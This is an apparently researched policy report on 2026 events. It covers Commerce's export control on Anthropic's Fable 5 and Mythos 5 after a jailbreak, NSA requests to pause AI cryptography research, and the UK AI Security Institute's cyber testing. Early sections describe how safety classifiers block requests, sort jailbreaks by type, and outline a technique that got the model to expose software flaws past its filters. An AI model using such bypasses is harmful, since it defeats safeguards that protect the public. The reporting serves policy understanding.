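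Anthropic relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests. It blocked clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding security flaws in a program. It also blocked many requests that were probably harmless, as a "safety margin", so that someone who got slightly past the filter would usually reach nothing useful.

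A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. A minor jailbreak reaches only into the safety margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a particular dangerous task, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous tasks. Before the launch, testers from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), though the company expected someone eventually would.

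### From the launch to the shutdown

Within two days, Amazon researchers had found some kind of jailbreak. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Amazon's motives are hard to judge because it develops rival models but is also a major investor in Anthropic and supplies its computing power.

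Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer and left its older ones running.

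The two sides blamed each other. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote on Saturday that officials had acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, Business Recorder reported. Other officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June 2 testing order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). That complaint is weak because the order was voluntary and the agencies had until August to set up the procedure it described.

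Anthropic complained about short notice, although it already knew about the jailbreak from Amazon and officials had been pressing it since the morning. But it had no written account of the threat and no chance to contest one before the order took effect.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why he thought the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Sacks made the government's fullest public case. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

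Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow. Broadly, it was a way of prompting Fable 5 to point out flaws in software, which the classifiers would normally have prevented. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

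If those tests are right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did not keep this ability from China, because a Chinese model already had it. The tests come from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from them, and its account changed slightly. On June 12 it described only the discovery of minor, previously known flaws, and on June 30 it also mentioned the exploit code.

Officials may also have worried more about what a better jailbreak could extract than about what Amazon's researchers had extracted, since Fable 5 had the full ability of Mythos 5 behind its filters. That worry was reasonable for a model three days old, but officials needed some evidence that the technique could be extended to justify a worldwide ban, and they have published none.

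Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision at a House hearing in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this function sits elsewhere in Commerce and cited CAISI. CAISI has not published its results, so the only public account of them comes from Anthropic. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards, which were on the version that Lutnick restricted, and the improved ones, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

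### How export law can apply to an online model

Commerce's export licensing powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for specified exports. Commerce can send such a letter immediately, without issuing a public rule. It has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

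A "deemed export" is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. If an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. Lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, so the order was slightly narrower than the ban on all foreign nationals that Anthropic described.

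Whether any of this covers a foreigner typing a question to Fable 5 depends on what is exported. One candidate is the model's weights (its parameters), which are the clearest example of technology but stay on the servers when a customer uses the model. A control on weights would therefore mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some the company needed to fix the jailbreak.

Another candidate is the model's answers. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks an answer might count as technology if it contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. But this would justify controlling those answers, not a student's help with an essay. Lutnick's letter named the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

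That leaves access to the running model, which Lutnick restricted and where his legal position was weakest. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS concluded that remote use of software is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked it.

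Commerce's best counterargument is that access to a model slowly transfers the technology, because users can copy the model by questioning it (distillation). Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to ordinary software. People can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations don't treat sharing that version with a foreigner as a deemed export. The analogy is good, and the distillation argument is also too broad, because it would apply to every leading American model.

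Lutnick also relied on a rule about "military-intelligence" users in particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos 5's reported hacking ability gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but found no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person in every country on that basis. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick for the evidence behind his finding and the criteria for reversing it. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that Congress requires for controls on emerging technology.

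No court ruled on the legality of Commerce's theory, so the department can try it again. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An IP address shows roughly where a computer is but doesn't identify its user's nationality. Many requests also reach a model through another company's software. If an American bank builds Fable 5 into its internal tools, Anthropic sees the bank's account but may not know whether a question came from a US citizen or a visa holder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that automated agents and tools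 could also send such requests indirectly.

The order took effect immediately and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, so a total shutdown was the safe choice. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose, because it made every customer feel the effects. It is difficult to see what else Anthropic could have done with Fable 5 that evening. Mythos 5 had far fewer users, and with a few days' notice Anthropic might have kept it running for partners that could limit access to Americans.

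### The terms of the return

Lutnick lifted the control in two steps. On Friday, June 26, he allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its foreign employees and to organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 remained restricted. On Tuesday, June 30, Lutnick withdrew the remaining restrictions, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

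By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of attempts. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which made Fable 5 less useful to programmers. When a request is blocked, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the less capable Opus 4.8.

Lutnick's letter of June 30 cites Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future ones. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Commerce reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic published its own, more detailed list of commitments:

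- **Early access:** the government can test both the model and its safeguards before the broad release of any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security. Anthropic's staff will work alongside the testers.
- **Reporting:** Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and tell officials about them, share its fixes for testing, and give officials its threat reports before publication.
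- **Research:** Anthropic will set up teams to work on the government's priorities and provide computing power for them.
- **Common standards:** Anthropic will help write a voluntary standard for all frontier developers.

Some of this was not new, since Anthropic had voluntarily let government scientists test its models before release for nearly two years. The bigger change was that a company could now lose its foreign market if it went back on its promises.

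Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a way to score jailbreaks. The score would depend on how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would get a low score for added ability because weaker models could do the same work. An agreed scale might have shortened the June dispute, but the companies writing it have an interest in low scores.

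### The NSA loses Mythos 5

Parts of the NSA had been using Anthropic's Mythos models despite the Pentagon's ban. A source told Defense One that some of the agency's analysts learned on Friday, apparently June 19, that they would lose Mythos 5. An official quoted by The Economist's defence editor said that the agency's red teams had also lost access, because their authority to use the model came through Project Glasswing. A second source told Defense One that the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements. This is plausible because neither Lutnick's order nor Anthropic's shutdown applied to Mythos Preview.

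The order didn't forbid the NSA from using Mythos 5, because the agency employs only American citizens. The red teams lost the model because they relied on a programme run by Anthropic, which had shut down Mythos 5 for all the programme's members. The White House had approved a direct contract between Anthropic and the NSA in May, but the official's account suggests it didn't yet cover this work. An agency with its own copy of the model and its own contract would have been less likely to lose access.

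Commerce's procedure made such an accident more likely. Kessler said at the July hearing that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department help review ordinary export licence applications. In such a review, someone at the Pentagon might have pointed out that its own red teams were using the model, though Hegseth publicly celebrated the control as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic. Baran reports that NSA reviewers had themselves raised concerns about the jailbreak, in which case the agency's advice contributed to its own loss.

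No public account gives the date the NSA regained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic could lawfully restore it on June 26 if the agency was on Lutnick's list, which included government agencies, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. From June 30, no one needed a licence. The red teams therefore probably went without it for one week to 18 days. A gap that short is unlikely to have done lasting damage, but it came while officials were saying that attackers would soon have similar tools.

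### Allied governments

Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes alliance, counted as foreign under Lutnick's order. The cutoff surprised them, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. On June 22, with the cutoff still in force, the alliance warned that frontier AI could sharply change cyberattacks and cyber defence within months.

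After weeks of negotiations, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost that access within days, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). At the G7 summit that month, governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give chosen countries access to the strongest models.

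Some Europeans saw the order as proof that Washington could switch off technology they depend on. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, rejects the idea that it was a deliberate weapon against allies. He allows in *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) that it may have been a legitimate or a disproportionate response to a security concern. He is probably right about the motive, because the order also hurt the NSA. European hospitals and ministries still have to plan for the next interruption, whatever the reason.

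The allies' difficulties continued after Lutnick withdrew the order. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to its international partners, but it was still "coordinating" with the government about doing so.

### What the control achieved and what it cost

The control did change Anthropic's position. Officials had asked the company to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable 5, and it had refused. Within 18 days of the control taking effect, it had produced a fix and promised the government earlier access to its most important models. Other companies noticed. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the June order.

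The fix blocked work that other available models could already do, so it probably made the world only slightly safer. But Anthropic's customers lost a product without warning, and Legion told the court that the loss was eroding its viability as a business. Security teams lost tools they used to find flaws, which is why more than 100 experts and executives had asked the administration to lift the restrictions. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that such shutdowns also push buyers toward cheaper Chinese models. It names no customer that switched during those 18 days, but its argument depends on how buyers will judge the risk of another shutdown.

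The export control contrasted sharply with the administration's stated policy. In May 2025 the Commerce Department had announced that it would rescind a Biden-era rule on exports of model weights because the rule "would have stifled American innovation". On June 2, 2026, Trump ruled out using his testing scheme to create mandatory licensing, and ten days later Lutnick imposed a licence requirement on two models. The requirement didn't violate Trump's order, but it gave developers much less reason to rely on his promise when deciding how to launch a model. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, called the licence requirement "cartoonish" and noted that the same administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

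Anthropic had partly invited the export control. In the same article, the security researcher Peter Girnus said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". Amodei had also argued that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but he wanted outside assessment of the danger and protection against arbitrary decisions. Lutnick's letter included neither.

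William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, is sceptical that they work well in any form. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he writes that loose controls let rivals get the technology, while tight ones encourage buyers and other countries to develop alternatives. He also doubts that technical fixes are ever permanent, a fair caution about Anthropic's 99% figure.

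Rasser proposes matching the remedy to the danger. Under his plan, a new testing agency would check a reported jailbreak within 72 hours. For a narrow jailbreak, the response would be a patch and closer monitoring. Only an acute threat would justify an emergency order, which would lapse unless written findings followed within 30 days. A 72-hour check seems feasible, since Anthropic had compared the reported behaviour with other models by the evening of June 12. Creating the agency would require an act of Congress, but Lutnick could already have taken the milder step of exempting Mythos 5's vetted partners on June 12, as he did for many of them two weeks later. The jailbreak concerned the filters on Fable 5, not Mythos 5, which had fewer filters to bypass and went only to those partners. With an exemption, the NSA's red teams could have kept working while Anthropic repaired the public model.

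## The encryption discoveries and the request that laboratories pause

In the autumn of 2026, according to press reports, the NSA asked America's leading AI laboratories to pause part of their research. The laboratories' unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The NSA had spent much of the year trying to get the strongest models for itself, so the request is the clearest case of an intelligence agency putting the risk of frontier AI ahead of its advantages. Officials have confirmed the discoveries but not the request.

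### An accord and a task force

In public, Trump was promising AI companies light regulation. Around the end of September, he hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord. According to Fortune, the industry would in effect police itself under the accord.

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its other members. Fortune also lists Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. Fortune mentions no deadline for the Force's work.

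Trump told the Force to keep America ahead in AI and to protect the interests of all Americans, but did not rank the two goals. The Force is to consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies. Two weeks later, Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the Force was concentrating on using current law to get the companies to behave responsibly. That approach is limited because no current law clearly lets the government stop a company from doing mathematics.

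VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety "almost certainly" influenced the choice of Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies. This inference is plausible, but he quotes no official to support it.

### What encryption protects

Encryption keeps bank logins, passwords, calls and chats private. It also helps secure cars and electrical grids (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Most secure connections start with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over a line anyone can tap. Related methods produce digital signatures, which show, for example, that a software update came from its maker.

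These methods depend on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. In RSA, the older of the two main kinds, a computer multiplies two huge prime numbers, and an attacker has to recover the primes from the product. In elliptic-curve cryptography, a computer starts at a known point on a curve and repeats an operation a secret number of times. An attacker who sees the final point has to work out that number.

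A mathematical weakness in encryption can be serious but still impractical to exploit. For a common 256-bit elliptic curve, the best publicly known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A machine that did a billion billion steps a second would need roughly 11 trillion years. A method that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be about 270 million times faster, and cryptographers might call the curve broken, but the same machine would still need 40,000 years. At 2⁸⁰ steps it would need two weeks. Nobody outside a small circle knows where the AI discoveries fall on this scale.

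The NSA has conflicting interests in a weakness like this because it both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and much of the world uses the same few algorithms. If it keeps the weakness secret, it may be able to read a foreign ministry's messages, but American banks stay exposed. Revealing the weakness lets both the banks and the ministry upgrade. In the 1970s, the agency pursued both interests in the Data Encryption Standard. It helped strengthen the algorithm against an attack that academics had not yet discovered, but it also pushed for a shorter key, which made the algorithm easier to break by trying every possible key.

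### From private talks to a public warning

The first public sign of the new ability came on July 28. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and the attack worked only on a version with fewer rounds than people use. Neither result affected systems in use. Anthropic had shared the research with the government before publishing it, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

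VandeHei reports that the administration and the laboratories had been talking privately about encryption since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked the laboratories to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it.

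*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic's research had been on hold since October. Google's work almost completely stopped in November.

The government went public on December 2, sooner than the companies had expected. NSA (2026) advised the owners of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if one were built, could quickly reverse the calculations behind RSA and elliptic curves, so the new algorithms use different mathematics.

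The NSA's release, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), described the companies' discoveries, together with quantum computing, as "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In a calmer joint statement issued the same day, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), NSA, and CISA wrote that the discoveries affected "some cryptography currently in use" but did not present an "immediate and widespread threat." The two statements are compatible, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but many readers noticed only the first. Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell sharply.

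According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA's accompanying guidance told operators to find and remove several encryption methods it had never approved for national security systems, including some common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. Where a system can't be upgraded yet, a larger version of an established algorithm, such as 3,072-bit RSA, may serve as a stopgap. The agency also wants "cryptographic agility", which *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) describes as the ability to swap algorithms quickly if AI finds new mathematical shortcuts.

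Defence and intelligence agencies faced an approaching January 1 deadline under CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms for national security systems (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). In June, Trump had given the rest of the government longer. Those agencies must switch their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by 2031, and have until 2035 to finish.

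On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They wrote that the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, "have always existed" and are not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They also brought forward the upgrade of their own systems, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

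### The secret discoveries and the published lattice results

Many people confused these secret discoveries with four papers that Anthropic published on November 30, two days before the NSA's warning. The papers concern lattices, the grid-like mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. An unreleased Claude model found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of those standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

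The lattice attack doesn't threaten today's encryption, which mostly doesn't use lattices, and it would need a quantum computer that nobody has. Sabin reports that a group of independent cryptographers found that even with such a computer, the attack would take far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. Matishak and Martin quote Anthropic's conclusion that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". The NSA left the lattice standards in its guidance.

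By contrast, the secret discoveries affect some algorithms in current use, and the companies say they do not affect the post-quantum standards. An organisation that moves to ML-KEM therefore avoids the secret weaknesses but accepts a small, published uncertainty about lattice cryptography. The move is worthwhile, though it makes the ability to switch algorithms more important, because a better lattice attack could force another change.

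No official has named the affected algorithms. Soghoian (2026) collects the hints in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said the government had briefed his company and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the secret may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, was "broken", and warned that cryptographers use that word in their own way. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

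The case that elliptic curves have failed looks somewhat stronger than the case that RSA has. If RSA as a whole had failed, the NSA is unlikely to have suggested a longer version of it as a stopgap. But Valsorda's inference is weak, because the agency had never approved the methods it told operators to remove and may have listed them as a matter of routine. Experts whom Geller (2026) interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

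### What is confirmed

The discoveries are much better established than the government's response to them:

| Claim | Who has made it | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in encryption now in use | American and British agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI | Which algorithms, and how much weaker they are |
| There is no immediate threat | The same | How long that will remain true |
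| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused research at the NSA's request | Anonymous sources in Geo News | What exactly they stopped, and for how long |
| The NSA has proposed rules for future research | The same two sources | Whether the rules would be binding |
| The administration has rejected or pulled back several models | VandeHei, who names no source | Which models, when and by what means |

Barrett reports that the NSA said on December 8 that it wasn't slowing AI. But DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. It could have made that request and still believe that it isn't slowing AI in general.

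The best on-the-record evidence of government pressure comes from OpenAI's Sam Altman. He said on a podcast that who sees such work, and when, is a decision "that the government correctly has decided they get to make". OpenAI and Anthropic also argued in their joint statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries, which suggests that someone had asked them to slow down.

### The rules the NSA has reportedly proposed

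The NSA has also sent the companies proposed rules for future work, according to the two sources in Geo News. People in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography research would need US security clearances. The agency would be the first to see any significant finding in AI-backed code-breaking. Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to use models to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. OpenAI and Anthropic have already announced safeguards against this use for both their internal and commercial models.

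The clearance rule would change the laboratories most. They employ experts from all over the world, and many foreigners can't get an American clearance. One source said the government might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers, who could then no longer read it. The laboratories would have to seek exemptions or restrict the research to American staff, which would leave fewer people able to judge whether a discovery is real.

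### What legal force a request has

A request has no legal force by itself, and the NSA does not regulate private research. The government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, which normally excludes a company's own mathematics unless the company did the work for the government. Congress has restricted information about the design of nuclear weapons no matter who produces it, but it has passed no such law for cryptography.

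Export controls are the most likely legal tool. Commerce could try to stop a laboratory from sharing particular code-breaking technology with foreigners, including its own foreign employees. But that power belongs to Commerce, not the NSA, and Commerce's rules generally exempt published research. The government treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes until the 1990s, when it tried and failed to keep control of many advanced encryption programs. In that decade, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein won rulings that encryption source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, although an appeals court later withdrew one of them to rehear the case.

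Voluntary early review by the government also has a precedent. In 1981 a panel called the Public Cryptography Study Group recommended that researchers send their papers to the NSA before publication, and some did. But academics could ignore the scheme without much fear of how the agency would respond.

AI companies in 2026 had more to lose. The government was a large customer, and they had seen how it treated Anthropic in March and June. A company might well treat a request from the NSA as an order, even if no court would enforce it. But Altman's remarks suggest that OpenAI may simply have agreed with the request. Outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more, and this may vary by company.

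### Models "rejected or pulled back"

VandeHei's broadest claim is that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, in what he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". He adds that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models".

He doesn't name the models, their developers or his sources, and each verb could mean several things. "Pulled back" might mean that officials asked a company to release a model to fewer customers, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June. The phrase might also cover Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though Anthropic had already released both. "Rejected" is harder to match with any published power, because the June testing scheme is voluntary. Perhaps officials told a company that they would object to a launch, and the company gave way.

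The known cases make informal vetting believable, but they don't show that officials have blocked models the public has never heard of. If officials have done so, the government's real policy differs a good deal from its published one. Developers would be launching products under an unacknowledged permission system that Congress couldn't easily oversee. VandeHei calls the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking", but admits that it isn't clear why officials keep the heavier regulation hidden.

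### The case for secrecy

Replacing encryption takes years, and details of a weakness would help attackers immediately. Engineers have to find every place where a system uses a vulnerable algorithm, including in equipment that can't accept new software. Cryptographers normally publish attacks so that others can check them, but they warn the makers of affected products first. Here the affected products include much of the internet, so the warning period has to be long.

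Asking the laboratories to stop the research goes further than asking them to keep it secret. Officials could argue that each new result, including any practical attack, is one more thing for spies to steal, and that the laboratories protect their secrets without much outside supervision. This is a good argument for a short pause while the companies improve their security.

The encryption discoveries are a weaker argument for a long pause than for a short one. One of the sources in Geo News said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, while CAISI estimated the gap at eight months in the spring. The government's deadline for repairing its own most important systems is 2030. Even if the gap is eight months, Chinese laboratories could have models as strong as today's American ones several years before the repairs are finished. They might still need luck, skilled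 mathematicians and a great deal of computing power to find the same weaknesses. But OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses independently within a few months, which suggests they are not especially hard to find with a strong enough model.

Secrecy also can't protect old messages. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A diplomatic cable intercepted in 2025 keeps its 2025 encryption, no matter how quickly the embassy upgrades. Only delaying the attack can still protect those messages, which is probably the best reason to slow the research.

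### The case against it

The most practical objection to a pause is that it also stops work on defences. The government is telling everyone to move to lattice-based standards, so this is a bad time to stop testing them with the strongest code-breaking models. Anthropic published its lattice papers after its reported pause began, so either it had finished the work earlier or the pause didn't cover lattices. If the pause does cover them, the world may learn about a serious flaw only after spending billions of dollars on the switch. OpenAI and Anthropic similarly write that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

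Models may also keep getting better at breaking encryption during the pause. The three agencies wrote on December 2 that frontier models threaten encryption because they can solve previously unsolved problems in mathematics. A company that stops its cryptography project but keeps training its models to be better at mathematics will still make them better at breaking encryption. It will also know less about what they can do, unless the pause allows testing before release.

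Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. He is right in the long run, but even a one-year monopoly would be useful if people spent the year upgrading. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts argue that controls on research would harm national security. The companies have a commercial interest in this argument, but waiting does have a real drawback, and one source put the pause at Anthropic at nearly two months.

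The request also has procedural problems. No public rule defines the research that companies should stop, so a smaller laboratory or a university can't know whether the request applies to it. Anthropic could take its supply-chain designation to court, but a company that disagrees with a private request has no formal decision to ask a judge to review. Outsiders also can't check who has complied. VandeHei could not establish whether every laboratory had paused, and a company that quietly carried on would gain an advantage over the ones that stopped.

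Secrecy has also made the repairs harder to plan. A hospital with a limited budget needs to know whether to replace its elliptic-curve systems before its RSA ones. NIST, which sets the civilian encryption standards, is the natural body to advise it, but Soghoian points out that NIST's December 3 statement named no algorithms and didn't seem to address the secret discoveries. As he understands it, the experts who know more have had to promise silence. He fears that a rushed upgrade will knock important systems offline, and would prefer that NIST speak for the government and that briefed cryptographers be allowed to talk publicly. NIST could start by naming the algorithms to replace first, without revealing any method. That would show rivals where to look, but Prince and Schneier have already pointed them in much the same direction.

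The NSA's own interests are the hardest problem to solve. The reported request covers the companies' research but not the agency's, and a right to see results first would give the NSA every important code-breaking discovery before anyone else could act on it. It could use that time to organise repairs or to read foreign messages. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. Even if the agency acted in good faith, the same officials would decide how dangerous a discovery is, how long to keep it secret and whether to use it.

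## Britain and China under the same pressures

Britain and China, like the United States, are buying AI for their armed forces while warning about the harm it could do. British officials argue about this conflict less in public than American officials do. Their biggest problem is that American companies own the best models and the American government can restrict access to them. China's leaders call for human control of AI while their military buys it, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone in Beijing objects.

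### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted a summit on AI risk at Bletchley Park. The institute describes itself as a directorate of the science department, a civilian ministry. In February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would leave aside bias and free speech and concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and fraud.

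Many people suspected Kyle of courting Trump, because days earlier Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration at an AI summit in Paris. But the institute's work changed less than its new name suggested. It had studied weapons and hacking from the start, and it continued to study whether people could lose control of AI.

The institute's findings can reach the security services by two known routes. One is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, and turns some of the results into advice for businesses. The other is a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm. Kyle announced the partnership along with the institute's new name. The institute doesn't publish what it tells intelligence and military officials in private, so outsiders can't trace a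 test result to a military decision.

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with drawing technical talent into government for less than private-sector pay. They add that it has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that giving it that power would require legislation. In that respect it is no stronger than CAISI, its much less well-funded American counterpart.

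### Measuring hacking skill in hours of human work

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks. The next month, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measured the growth of that capability using the "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability.

The researchers measured the length of each hacking task in a test suite by the time a human expert would need to complete it. They timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Then they ran the models, allowing each 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task, and calculated the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes.

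In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate (16 × 2^(12/8)) and about 94 minutes at the faster one (16 × 2^(12/4.7)).

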